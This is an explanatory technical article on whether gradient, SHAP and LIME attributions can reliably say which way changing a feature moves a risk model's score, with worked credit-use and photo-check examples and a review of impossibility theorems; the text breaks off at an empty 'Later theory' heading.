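# When an explanation gives the wrong direction: testing claims about how a feature moves a model's score

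## What a directional claim says and how it can be wrong

A directional claim is a statement that moving one named input of a model in a named direction would raise or lower the model's output. For example, "If you used less of your credit limit, your risk score would fall." Institutions make such claims when they explain an automated score to the person it concerns, and readers often infer them from a chart of "factors that raised your score". If the person makes the change and the score moves in the opposite direction from the one claimed, the claim is reversed.

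The models in question are risk models, which take a list of facts about a case, called features (income, age, the share of a credit limit in use), and return a number called the risk score, such as the predicted probability that a borrower will default or a patient will relapse. Institutions usually turn the score into a decision with a cut-off. A lender, for example, might decline everyone who scores 0.5 or higher. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the decision switches, which for this lender is every combination of features that scores exactly 0.5. Far from the boundary, a person can follow a reversed claim for a while without changing the decision. Close to it, a small change in the right direction may be enough for approval, but a person who follows the reversed claim will make the opposite change.

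Many risk models are too complicated to interpret directly. One common type adds up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Developers therefore compute a separate explanation for each prediction afterwards, usually a feature attribution. This gives each feature a signed number meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. Three attribution methods are common, and they measure different things.

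### What the gradient, SHAP and LIME compute

The gradient is the simplest. Write $f(x)$ for the risk score of a case $x$. The gradient's entry for feature $j$ is the slope of the score in that feature while the others stay fixed:

$$g_j(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient as an explanation of single predictions. A positive entry means the score rises when the feature increases slightly, and a negative entry means it falls. The gradient is therefore a directional claim, but only for very small steps. It also needs a smooth model. A decision tree's output is flat between splits, so the gradient there is zero even if the score jumps a short distance away.

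Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which measures a distance from an average. It needs background data, a set of reference cases such as a sample of past applicants. The calculation begins with the average score over the background, then fixes the features one after another at the values of the case in hand, and credits each feature with the change in the average score when its turn comes. Because the change depends on which features came before, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

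$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the average score when the features in $S$ have the case's values and the rest vary as they do in the background. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ precede $j$.

Suppose a model has two features, credit use and income. The background average is 0.30, fixing only the applicant's credit use brings it to 0.36, fixing only income brings it to 0.40, and the applicant's actual score is 0.42. Credit use adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its attribution is the mean of the two, 0.04. Income adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.08. The two attributions add up to 0.12, the gap between the applicant's score and the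 background average. This property is called completeness.

The formula doesn't specify how the absent features should vary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the main options. One draws the missing values from the background regardless of the values already fixed, and another draws them only from cases that share those fixed values. The two are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, so a single prediction can have two different sets of SHAP values, both correctly computed.

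LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to sample inputs around the case, run the black box on each, and fit a linear model $g$ that gives nearby samples more weight:

$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as a sample $z$ gets further from the case, and $z'$ is a simplified version of $z$. The term $\Omega$ penalises explanations with too many terms. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions, and it is natural to take them for slopes because they come from a local linear fit.

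By default, LIME's coefficients for numeric tabular data compare ranges of a feature's values and are not slopes. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed this default in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The program cuts each feature into four bins at its quartiles. For every sample, it picks a random bin for each feature, draws a value inside it, and records only a 1 if the bin contains the case being explained or a 0 if it does not. The linear model is fitted to these ones and zeros, not to the values. Each coefficient therefore compares being in the case's bin with being outside it, and two cases that share all their bins get the same explanation apart from sampling noise. An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), notes that with bins "we lose the obvious link with the gradient of the function". According to later work that Garreau and von Luxburg cite, versions of LIME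 without binning stay close to the gradient. The two procedures, both called LIME, can give coefficients that differ in sign for the same case.

### Two statements that sound alike

A SHAP value of +0.04 for credit use supports a sentence like "your credit use raised your score compared with typical applicants", which describes where the applicant stands relative to the background. "Lowering your credit use would lower your score" is a different claim, about what would happen if the applicant's credit use changed. In everyday speech, people easily infer the second claim from the first, reasoning that if something pushed the score up, less of it should bring the score down.

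An attribution's sign shows whether a feature's current value raised or lowered the score, but not how the score would change if the feature increased. For example, a low income may well have an attribution of +0.08 in a credit model, yet nobody concludes that earning even less would help. Readers already believe that more income is good for credit, and they use that belief, rather than the attribution, to silently reverse the advice.

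The same thing is visible in the simplest possible model. For a linear model with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, and with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution in closed form:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$$

The weight is the slope, and it is the same for everybody. The bracket is the person's value minus the average, so it is positive for people above the average and negative for people below it. If a model gives credit use a weight of 0.5 and the average use is 0.5, then someone at 0.8 gets +0.15 and someone at 0.2 gets −0.15, though using less credit would lower both scores at the same rate. A reader who knows the weight can separate the two factors, but only in a linear model, because a nonlinear model has no single weight.

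Researchers as well as laypeople confuse the two statements. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues describe it as a standard belief in the research literature that a positive attribution means raising the feature raises the output, and they show that this is false in general for SHAP and related methods.

### A loan applicant who uses too little credit

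An invented example with one feature makes the failure exact. Let $u$ be the share of an applicant's credit line in use, from 0 to 1, and let the risk score be

$$f(u) = 0.2 + 1.6\,(u - 0.5)^2$$

The curve is a U with its lowest point at half use. One possible reason for this shape is that people who use nearly all their credit may be in trouble, while people who use almost none have given the lender little information to judge them by. The background data are uniform, so every level of use is equally common, and the average risk over the background is $0.2 + 1.6/12 = 0.333$. The lender declines applications with a risk of 0.5 or above. The decision boundary, where $f(u) = 0.5$, is at $u = 0.067$ and $u = 0.933$, and the lender approves applications between these values.

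An applicant has $u = 0.05$. Her risk is $0.2 + 1.6 \times 0.45^2 = 0.524$, so the lender declines her. With a single feature there is only one order to average over, so the SHAP value is her score minus the average score, $0.524 - 0.333 = +0.191$. Her explanation lists credit use as the factor that raised her risk. She has heard that heavy borrowing is bad for credit, so she concludes that she should use less credit.

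If she pays her balance down to zero, her risk score rises to 0.60, which puts her further from approval. If she instead raises her credit use by two percentage points, to $u = 0.07$, her score is 0.496 and the lender approves the loan. The explanation was computed correctly, but its natural reading led her to lower her credit use when she needed to raise it.

LIME with its default bins misleads her in the same way. Her bin runs from 0 to 0.25. If the samples are spread evenly within the bins, the average score is 0.433 inside her bin and 0.300 outside it. The coefficient is the difference, +0.133. The gradient at $u = 0.05$ is $3.2 \times (0.05 - 0.5) = -1.44$, which correctly implies that a small increase in use would lower the score. LIME without bins would also give a coefficient near -1.44 if it were fitted closely enough around her.

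| Credit use | Risk score | Decision | SHAP | LIME with quartile bins | Gradient | Would slightly less use lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.524 | declined | +0.191 | +0.133 | −1.44 | no |
| 0.07 | 0.496 | approved | +0.163 | +0.133 | −1.38 | no |
| 0.40 | 0.216 | approved | −0.117 | −0.133 | −0.32 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.216 | approved | −0.117 | −0.133 | +0.32 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.524 | declined | +0.191 | +0.133 | +1.44 | yes |

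The rows for 0.40 and 0.60 matter more than the applicant's bad luck because they have the same SHAP value, −0.117, but opposite slopes. Any rule that uses only the SHAP value and the feature's name must give both people the same advice, which will be wrong for one of them. Similarly, the two declined applicants at 0.05 and 0.95 have identical explanations, but "use less credit" is good advice for only one of them.

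In this model, the SHAP value is positive below 0.211 and above 0.789, while the slope is negative below 0.5 and positive above it. The two signs disagree from 0 to 0.211 and from 0.5 to 0.789, which is exactly half of the range, so the sign of the SHAP value predicts direction no better than chance. That result is specific to this curve and this background, and the sign would do far better for a model that only rises with credit use. Bilodeau and colleagues give similar one-feature examples, including models that are identical near the applicant but get SHAP values of 0 and 1 because they differ far away. They also prove that the problem is general for sufficiently flexible models.

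A model trained on real data can also produce a U-shape. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on a classic set of flower measurements to separate one species of iris, versicolor, from two others. According to the gradients, smaller petals distinguished setosa flowers from versicolor, and larger petals distinguished virginica flowers. So as petal size increases, the score for "not versicolor" falls and then rises, as risk does with credit use.

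The size of the step matters as well. For the applicant at 0.05, "using more credit would lower your risk" is true of any increase that leaves her below 0.95. At 0.95 her score is back to 0.524, and beyond that it is worse than where she started. So a directional claim that anyone can check has to fix a starting case $x$, a feature $j$, a direction and a step $\delta$, with the other features held still. The claim that the step lowers the score is then right if

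$$f(x_1, \dots, x_j + \delta, \dots, x_d) < f(x)$$

and reversed if the inequality goes the other way. If the score does not move at all, the claim is still wrong, but acting on it makes nothing worse as far as the model is concerned.

### The model, the attribution and the world

People who say an explanation "got the direction wrong" may be comparing it with any of three things, and evidence about one is often mistaken for evidence about another.

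One can compare the claim with the model by changing the feature and looking at the new score. Most of what follows is about this comparison. In lending, it also has the most immediate consequences, because the model's score decides the application whether or not the model is right about who repays. Faithfulness is the general term for a match between an explanation and the model's behaviour. It doesn't depend on whether the model is any good, so an explanation can be faithful to a model that predicts badly.

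Authors differ on how an explanation should match the model. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation corresponds to the model's behaviour near the case. They measure it by how well the simple model reproduces the black box's outputs on the weighted samples. Potyka, Yin and Toni object in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) that a good numerical fit can hide what the model relies on. Their example is a credit model that has learnt to give low scores to everyone in an ethnic group, in data where most of that group also has low incomes. An approximation that uses only income may fit the scores well but leave out ethnicity, making the model look unbiased.

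Potyka and colleagues propose a stricter condition on signs, which they call qualitative faithfulness. If a feature's attribution is positive, raising the feature must raise the output and lowering it must lower the output, at least within some distance of the case. In the loan example, the SHAP value of +0.191 fails this condition, though it still accounts for the gap between the applicant's score and the average, as SHAP is designed to do. Researchers have not settled what an attribution is supposed to mean, so the explanation could be called unfaithful or merely misread, but the directional claim is wrong either way. Potyka and colleagues also use a U-shaped classifier to show that no single sign could be right over the model's whole range, and that the region where one can be right shrinks as the case approaches the turning point.

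One can instead compare the claim with the attribution it was written from. People do this when they check sentences that software or a language model has written from a table of attributions. The check catches copying errors but not the error in the loan example. "Using less credit would lower your risk" would pass, because it agrees with the +0.191 as most people would read it. The correct advice, to use slightly more credit, would fail because it would appear to contradict that value.

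*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of written credit explanations, found that the system it examined averages the sizes of the attributions and discards their signs before passing them to the language model, which therefore has no information about how reliable a direction is. The audit also measured how consistently each feature's attribution took the same sign across applicants. The loan's share of income did so in 79% of cases, the loan grade in 76% and the applicant's income in only 53%, close to chance, even though the score was most sensitive to income. The audit attributes part of this inconsistency to an interaction in which income raises risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise.

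If the attributions measure distance from an average, as SHAP values do, a perfectly steady effect of income would produce nearly the same 53%, because people below the average income would get one sign and people above it the other. A sign that varies between applicants shows that "income raised this person's risk" does not generalise to everyone. Finding out whether the model's response to income also changes direction requires testing the model itself.

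The last comparison is between the claim and what happens in the world when the feature changes. A claim can be right about the model's score but wrong about the outcome that the score is meant to predict. Suppose the applicant at 0.05 raises her use to 0.07 by buying a few things on a card she never needed. Her score drops and the loan is approved, but the purchases probably didn't make her more likely to repay.

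In medicine the gap is more dangerous, because a patient wants to avoid the disease and gains nothing from a better score alone. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a hospital population in which they controlled all the causes, and trained a model on 20,000 cases that predicted kidney disease well. Of all the inputs, insulin was the most strongly associated with the disease, and patients who took it got higher predicted risks, although insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, but it was not among the model's inputs. "Without the insulin prescription your score would be lower" would describe the model accurately, but stopping the insulin would probably harm the patient. The model also got the direction wrong for age. Older people in the simulation were more likely to develop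 the disease, but the model predicted lower risk with age because its data covered only people in hospital, where the older patients had often come in for other reasons.

The SHAP documentation includes a similar warning, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. They simulated 10,000 subscribers and trained a model to predict who would renew. In the model, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. In the simulation, reporting a bug actually had no effect on renewal, encountering one reduced it, and discounts slightly increased it. The model's directions were wrong because customers who needed the product used it more and reported more bugs, while sales staff gave their best discounts to people who were about to leave. Both simulations were built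 to make the point, so they show that a model's directions can differ from the real ones, but not how often they do.

Querying the model further cannot close this gap, because the model contains only the associations in its training data. Information about causes can help. Advertising spend looked useful in the subscriber model but had no effect on renewal. Dillon and colleagues could remove this misleading association by adjusting for usage and recent upgrades, the two recorded features that drove both spending and renewal. Discounts are harder because nobody had recorded how much each customer needed the product. To learn what a discount does, the company would have to give some out at random or find a situation close to random assignment.

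## Proofs about what an attribution can say about direction

Two theorems from 2022 extend the problem beyond the invented model that scored the applicant who used too little of her credit line. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for flexible models, using attributions from SHAP and similar methods to infer which way the score moves when a feature changes is not guaranteed to beat guessing. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that, for some models, no explanation method can both change its explanations gradually from one person to the next and give everyone who could get a better decision a direction that works. Both theorems compare the explanation with the model, not with the world.

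### Completeness and linearity

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers any attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, the property that made the attributions for credit use and income add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the background average. The other, linearity, concerns models whose score is a sum of separate curves, one per feature: $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$. The curves can have any shape. A linear method gives feature $j$ the same attribution it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. But a model with one feature has only one attribution, and completeness fixes its value. If $X$ is a random background case, the attribution to feature $j$ in a sum of this kind is therefore

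$$\Phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

This is the height of the curve at the person's value minus its average height over the background. There is no slope in it.

SHAP has both properties when it draws the absent features from the background regardless of the values already fixed, as most software does. Integrated Gradients also has both, if the model is reasonably smooth. It moves in a straight line from a reference case to the person's case and adds up the model's slopes along the way. The gradient and LIME are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

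Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the other version of SHAP, which draws values for absent features only from cases that share the fixed values, but they leave the proof to future work. When features are independent, the two versions agree, so the theorem already applies. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that switching to the second version does not help rank two correlated features that matter equally. This does not supply the missing proof, because even a stable ranking would leave open the direction in which each feature moves the score.

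### Two models, one attribution

The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the case, then changes the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. It needs two assumptions. First, at least one background case must lie outside the neighbourhood of the case, meaning the range of changes the reader is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions exactly. Tree ensembles have flat pieces where the proof uses sloping ones, but the same method works if one adjusts the height of the flat pieces.

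Suppose a model has one feature, credit use, with a background spread evenly from 0 to 1. The applicant is at 0.5, and the neighbourhood runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The risk score rises in a straight line from 0.4 to 0.6 across the neighbourhood, so her score is 0.5. For her attribution to be +0.10, the average score over the background must be 0.40. The neighbourhood holds a fifth of the background at an average score of 0.5, so it contributes 0.10 to that average. Below the neighbourhood, a flat score of 0.40 contributes 0.16. The remaining 0.14 must come from above the neighbourhood, and a score that falls in a straight line from 0.60 to 0.10 provides it.

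The last stretch must rise to 0.85 to give −0.05 instead. Reflecting both curves from left to right gives two models in which the score decreases near the applicant. The averages are unchanged, so the attributions are too.

| Near the applicant | Score at 0 | at 0.4 | at 0.5 | at 0.6 | at 1 | Background average | Attribution at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
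| rises | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| falls | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| falls | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −0.05 |

An applicant who learns only that her attribution is +0.10 cannot tell the first row from the third. Tilting both outer pieces can give either the rising or the falling model any attribution from −0.20 to +0.20 while keeping the score between 0 and 1. If the model's output is unbounded, as it is in log-odds, the attribution is also unbounded.

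The general proof uses the same calculation, setting one outer slope to zero and solving a linear equation for the other. With several features, it builds such a curve for each and adds the curves together. Because of linearity, each attribution can be chosen separately, so a reader who sees the attributions of all the features can infer no more about direction than a reader who sees only one. The curves don't have to be steep. In the table, no outer piece has a slope steeper than 1.25, compared with 1 near the applicant, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that the theorem still holds when there is a limit on how fast the model can change.

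To measure how little the reader learns, they treat the reader as someone running a statistical test. The reader sees the attributions, knows nothing else about the model, and must answer "rises" or "falls". Specificity is the probability of answering "rises" when the score does rise, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "falls" when it does fall. Each is the probability for the least favourable model that fits the description. The theorem is that

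$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

This follows from the construction, which gives a rising model and a falling model with identical attributions. A reader who sees only the attributions answers "falls" with the same probability $h$ for both models, so their specificity is at most $1-h$ and their sensitivity is at most $h$. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. No rule for reading attributions can guarantee a better combination of specificity and sensitivity than guessing in these ways.

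The same bound holds for recourse, a change that gets a person a better decision. Bilodeau and colleagues formalise this as whether raising the feature gives a better score on average than lowering it. The bound also holds for whether the feature matters at all near the case. Bilodeau and colleagues cite clinical trial research by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. That inference is not valid in general, because an attribution can be zero even where the slope is steep.

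### How far a worst case reaches

A guarantee about the worst-case model gives no error rate for the models that lenders and hospitals train. The construction changes the model where the background data lie, which is where training constrains it most. The first and third models in the table differ by 0.30 at both ends of the range, so a lender could use its repayment records to rule out at least one of them. Trained models may have enough structure for attributions to work. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves this open, so they ran experiments on trained networks.

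But the applicant has seen neither the records nor the model. If she gets the direction right, she has used something other than the attribution, such as a general belief about what lenders like.

Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result about averages, for a family of curves too simple for the main theorem to cover. The models are $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $n$ at least 2, the case is $x = 1$, and $a$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The slope at the case is $na - 1$, which is positive when $a > 1/n$. If the background has mean zero, the attribution is

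$$\Phi = a\,(1 - m) - 1, \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[X^n]$$

and this is positive only when $a > 1/(1-m)$. They take $m$ between 1/2 and 1, which puts the second threshold above 2, while the first is at most 1/2. For any $a$ in between, the slope is positive and the attribution negative. A standard normal draw lands between 1/2 and 2 with probability 0.286, and it exceeds $1/n$ with probability below one half. The two signs therefore disagree with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. With $n = 2$, $a = 1$ and $m = 0.6$, for instance, the slope is +1 and the attribution is −0.6.

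The proposition does not state that the background must have mean zero, but its proof uses this condition, and the result can fail without it. Let $n = 2$ and set every background case to 0.9. Then $m = 0.81$, which is in the required range, but the signs disagree only for $a$ between 0.5 and 0.526, a probability of less than 1%. When the background is just below the case being explained, the SHAP value is the effect of a short step upwards, so its sign follows the slope. How often the sign misleads therefore depends heavily on where the background lies relative to that case.

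### Small steps and the gradient

The gradient does not depend on the background, so the model's behavior far from the case cannot affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step, a test using only the gradient can distinguish without error between models whose score barely moves near the case and models whose score moves appreciably. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be as bad as guessing at the same task, however small the step.

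How small a step is "small enough" depends on the model, because the proof derives the step size from a single model's derivative. No one step size works for every model in a flexible class, although the proposition reads as though one would. For any step fixed in advance, the class contains a model whose score is flat at the case and starts to rise halfway through the step. Its gradient at the case is zero, the same as that of a model whose score never changes.

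Potyka and colleagues also arrive at the gradient, but they start from what a sign should mean. They require signs to match the model's response, a condition they call qualitative faithfulness, and they define versions of it that differ in strength. A method is locally faithful if, for every case, the signs are right within some distance of that case, and globally faithful if they are right at every distance.

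Both versions restrict only nonzero attributions, so a method that assigned zero to every feature would pass. The strong version rules this out by requiring that the output stay constant nearby whenever the attribution is zero. No method can satisfy the strong version at the bottom of a U-shaped curve, where the feature matters but neither sign is right.

For differentiable models, Potyka and colleagues prove that the gradient is locally faithful and that no locally faithful method can have the opposite sign to the gradient. A method's attribution may differ from the gradient in size, but if it has the opposite sign, it gives the wrong direction for a very small change in the feature.

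But people who want a loan rarely make very small changes, and the slope may have the opposite sign after a larger one.

### Why the right direction can jump

Fokkema and colleagues begin with what a person can do. Someone at $x$ can reach any point within a distance $\delta$, subject to constraints such as the fact that nobody gets younger. Some of those points may bring enough benefit, for example an approval. Read the explanation as an arrow from $x$. It is recourse sensitive if it points towards at least one reachable point with enough benefit, whenever there is one:

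$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some such point } y$$

This standard is lenient because the arrow's length does not matter, any of several good directions will do, and the arrow can be anything for a person with no way to succeed. The other requirement, continuity, means that a small change in $x$ changes the arrow only slightly, so near-identical applicants get near-identical advice.

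For some continuous models, no explanation has both properties. This theorem holds for almost any measure of benefit based on the scores before and after the change. Its other conditions only exclude trivial cases, such as when everybody is already satisfied or nobody could ever be satisfied.

Their running example is a program that checks profile pictures, prompted by van Erven's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. The program accepts a photo if the person is sufficiently brighter or darker than the background. Let $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the program accepts the photo exactly when $x^2 \ge 1$, and suppose a user can change $x$ by at most 1.

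At $x = 0.2$ the user should raise $x$ by 0.8, because lowering it to −1 would take a change of 1.2. At $x = -0.2$ the user should lower it for the same reason. The arrow must therefore be positive for every $x$ between 0 and 1 and negative for every $x$ between −1 and 0. A continuous arrow with these signs is zero at $x = 0$, which gives the user no direction even though moving either way would succeed. If the arrow is not zero there, it is discontinuous at that point.

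Letting users change $x$ by more does not help. If they can change it by 1.5, both directions work from −0.5 to 0.5, but a continuous arrow still has to pass through zero somewhere in that range. Lowering the limit to 0.5 solves the problem because users between −0.5 and 0.5 then cannot get their photos accepted at all, so the arrow can pass through zero there without failing anyone it could have helped. For changes to a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues turn this into an exact test. In essence, a continuous explanation that always works exists if the users who can get accepted can be split into two groups, one told to increase the feature and one told to decrease it, with a gap between the groups.

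They also ran the common methods on toy photos. For one rejected photo, the gradient methods and LIME with automatic regions gave zero for every pixel, SHAP gave a barely visible negative value, and LIME with hand-marked regions gave a large positive value everywhere. All four maps are flat, and making a whole photo lighter or darker doesn't change its contrast.

A method can fail this theorem without making a reversed claim. The gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$, which has the right sign everywhere except at 0, where it gives no direction. A method that always finds the nearest accepted photo gives a good direction everywhere but jumps at 0. Integrated Gradients, however, can give the wrong direction. On the bell curve $e^{-x^2}$ with the reference case at the peak, its attribution is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative on both sides. To lower the score, a person must move away from the peak. Reading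 the minus sign the same way on both sides therefore sends people on one side toward the peak, and those who start far enough out cannot cross it and come down the other side.

Bilodeau and colleagues say these failures happen near the decision boundary, meaning the place where the right direction switches, not the cut-off between approval and refusal. In the photo example, the direction switches at 0, which is as far from acceptance as a photo can be. So this theorem gives no particular reason to expect wrong directions for borderline cases, whereas the theorem about SHAP applies to any case.

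### Ways around the jump

If one requirement has to go, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity, because the explanation is meant to help the person get a better decision. The jumps affect more than the people exactly at points with two equally near routes to approval. Those points often form a set of zero volume, like the single point 0 above, but around each is a neighbourhood of people who get very different advice from others almost identical to them.

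Researchers disagree about whether explanations should be continuous. Potyka and colleagues argue that explanations need to be stable only where the model is. That is a good answer to complaints about noisy gradients, but this conflict remains even for a smooth model such as $x^2$. Its gradient is continuous and locally faithful, yet it fails a user at 0, whom only a long step would help.

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the arrow to the nearest approved case is both continuous and recourse sensitive if the approved cases form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved cases is also approved. Linear models meet this condition when people can change their features freely. So does the U-shaped loan model, even though its slope changes sign, because its approvals form one interval, from 0.067 to 0.933. The arrow is +0.017 for the applicant at 0.05, −0.017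 for someone at 0.95, and zero for anyone already approved. SHAP misled the applicant at 0.05, but nothing in the model forces an explanation to do so.

An explanation can also avoid this problem by describing the change in terms of a more abstract quantity, if the model is linear in one. For example, "increase the contrast" is right for every rejected photo, including the one at 0, though the user still has to work out how.

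Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving a set of directions where several would work. With a reach of 1.5, users between −0.5 and 0.5 would learn that they can make the person either lighter or darker relative to the background. Users further out would learn the one direction that works. The set gains or loses directions as $x$ changes, but two users with nearly the same photo never get contradictory sets.

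### Linear and monotone models

Bilodeau and colleagues say that every method recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly. SHAP does so only if the reader divides the attribution by the difference between the person's feature value and the average, which is impossible when the two are equal.

Without the division, the sign gives the right direction only for applicants with above-average incomes. Incomes are skewed, so fewer than half of all applicants earn more than the mean. If 35% do, a reader who takes a positive attribution to mean "more income, more risk" and a negative one to mean "more income, less risk" will be right for 35% of applicants, even if the model is not a worst case.

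Potyka and colleagues found the pattern in logistic regressions, which are linear apart from a final squashing step, trained on data about banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes. They compared the order of the model's weights with the order of each method's attributions. The average rank correlation was 1 for the gradient and at least 0.97 for LIME. For SHAP it was −0.07 on the banknotes, 0.27 on the tumours and 0.17 on the diabetes data. They count this against SHAP's faithfulness, and SHAP's attributions would certainly mislead anyone who took them for weights. But these attributions measure distance from an average, so the low correlations should be expected and don't show an error in the SHAP software.

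Real scores are often nonlinear, and a monotone constraint allows for curves while still fixing the direction in which a feature can move the score. A developer can, for example, train a credit model so that the risk score never rises with income. No model in this class has risk rising with income, so the construction behind the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not work here. "A higher income will not raise your score" is then true for every applicant and every increase in income, as long as the other features stay fixed. The lender could tell applicants this without computing an attribution, because the constraint guarantees it. A higher income may still leave the score unchanged, because a monotone curve can have flat stretches.

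Potyka and colleagues show that, for differentiable monotone models, the gradient's signs correctly show whether the score rises or falls, however far a feature is moved. SHAP's signs can be wrong for these models, as the linear case shows.

SHAP-type methods can have a weaker property called demand monotonicity. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) defines this to mean that if the model's score never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature should never lower its attribution. Baseline Shapley has this property, but integrated gradients does not. Baseline Shapley is the version of SHAP that takes the values of absent features from a single reference case, as *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) describes.

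Potyka and colleagues treat demand monotonicity and qualitative faithfulness as the same idea, but in a linear model an attribution can satisfy the first and not the second. Suppose credit use has a weight of 0.5 and a reference value of 0.5. When a person's use goes from 0.2 to 0.3, the attribution rises from −0.15 to −0.10, as demand monotonicity requires. This rise shows that using more credit raises the score, but the attribution is negative throughout, so its sign does not show the direction.

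Choosing a reference case with the lowest possible value of every feature can make the attributions' signs match the features' directions. Each contribution then compares the score at the person's value with the score at a lower value, so in a monotone model the attribution can't be negative for a feature that raises the score or positive for one that lowers it. But this works only because the model is monotone, and someone who knows that usually knows the directions already.

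### When a LIME coefficient contradicts common sense

People also use the direction an explanation gives to challenge a model. Suppose LIME gives a positive coefficient for the amount an applicant wants to borrow, which suggests that asking for more improves the chance of approval. Most people would expect the opposite. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) works out what such a conflict proves.

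The common-sense expectation is, in their terms, a monotonicity rule. It concerns the true probability of repayment and not the model's estimate. Assume that the rule is correct and that the true probability rises with feature $k$, while LIME's coefficient $w_k$ is negative. Let LIME draw its samples $z$ from a limited neighbourhood, with the features independent of one another. The theorem is that if the linear model $g$ fits the black box well enough, namely if

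$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(z) - f(z))^2\bigr] < \mathrm{Var}(w_k z_k)$$

then somewhere in the neighbourhood the model's estimate differs from the true probability.

If the model were right everywhere nearby, its output would rise with feature $k$, as the true probability does. LIME's line falls, and the closest a rising curve can come to a falling line is to stay flat at the line's average height. The mean squared error between the two is then the variance on the right-hand side of the condition on the fit. If LIME's line fits the model with a smaller error than this, the model's output can't be rising everywhere nearby, so the model must be wrong somewhere nearby. For a coefficient of −2 and samples spread evenly within 0.1 of the case, the mean squared error has to be below 0.0133.

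The argument uses the true probability only to establish that the model's curve rises. The same steps therefore show, without assuming anything about the true probability, that if a negative coefficient fits this well, raising the feature lowers the model's score somewhere in the neighbourhood, though not necessarily where the applicant is. A SHAP value offers no such guarantee about direction. LIME's default settings for tabular data do not meet the conditions for this result, because they sample the whole range of each feature and fit the line to bins.

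An error in the model near an applicant does not make the decision wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example in which the true probability of repayment is $x$ and the model's estimate is $2x$ up to 0.5 and $2 - 2x$ above it. For an applicant at $x = 0.6$, LIME fits the model perfectly with a coefficient of −2. This direction is wrong, because the true probability rises with $x$, and the estimates are also far off. At $x = 0.55$, for example, the model gives 0.9. But the lender approves anyone whose probability is above 0.5, and both the model's estimate and the true probability are above 0.5 throughout the neighbourhood, so the flaw gives the applicant no ground for overturning the decision.

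Freiesleben and colleagues also looked for a conflict in the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, using a decision tree that they deliberately overfitted by letting it grow without limit. One rejected applicant had asked for 1,344. LIME gave the amount a positive weight of 0.06, and running the model again showed that a request for 1,382 would have succeeded. So LIME had the model's direction right and revealed that the model was strange. They picked this applicant because, of all those rejected, this one had the nearest successful alternative. The tree's accuracy was 68%, while approving everyone would have scored about 70%. The case shows that such conflicts can occur in a trained model, but not how often they do.

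The rule may also be mistaken. Very high incomes can go with irregular self-employment, for example, and might then rightly count against an applicant. A surprising direction can therefore come from a misleading explanation, a bad model or a wrong expectation, and LIME's coefficient alone is not enough to identify which.

### Later theory

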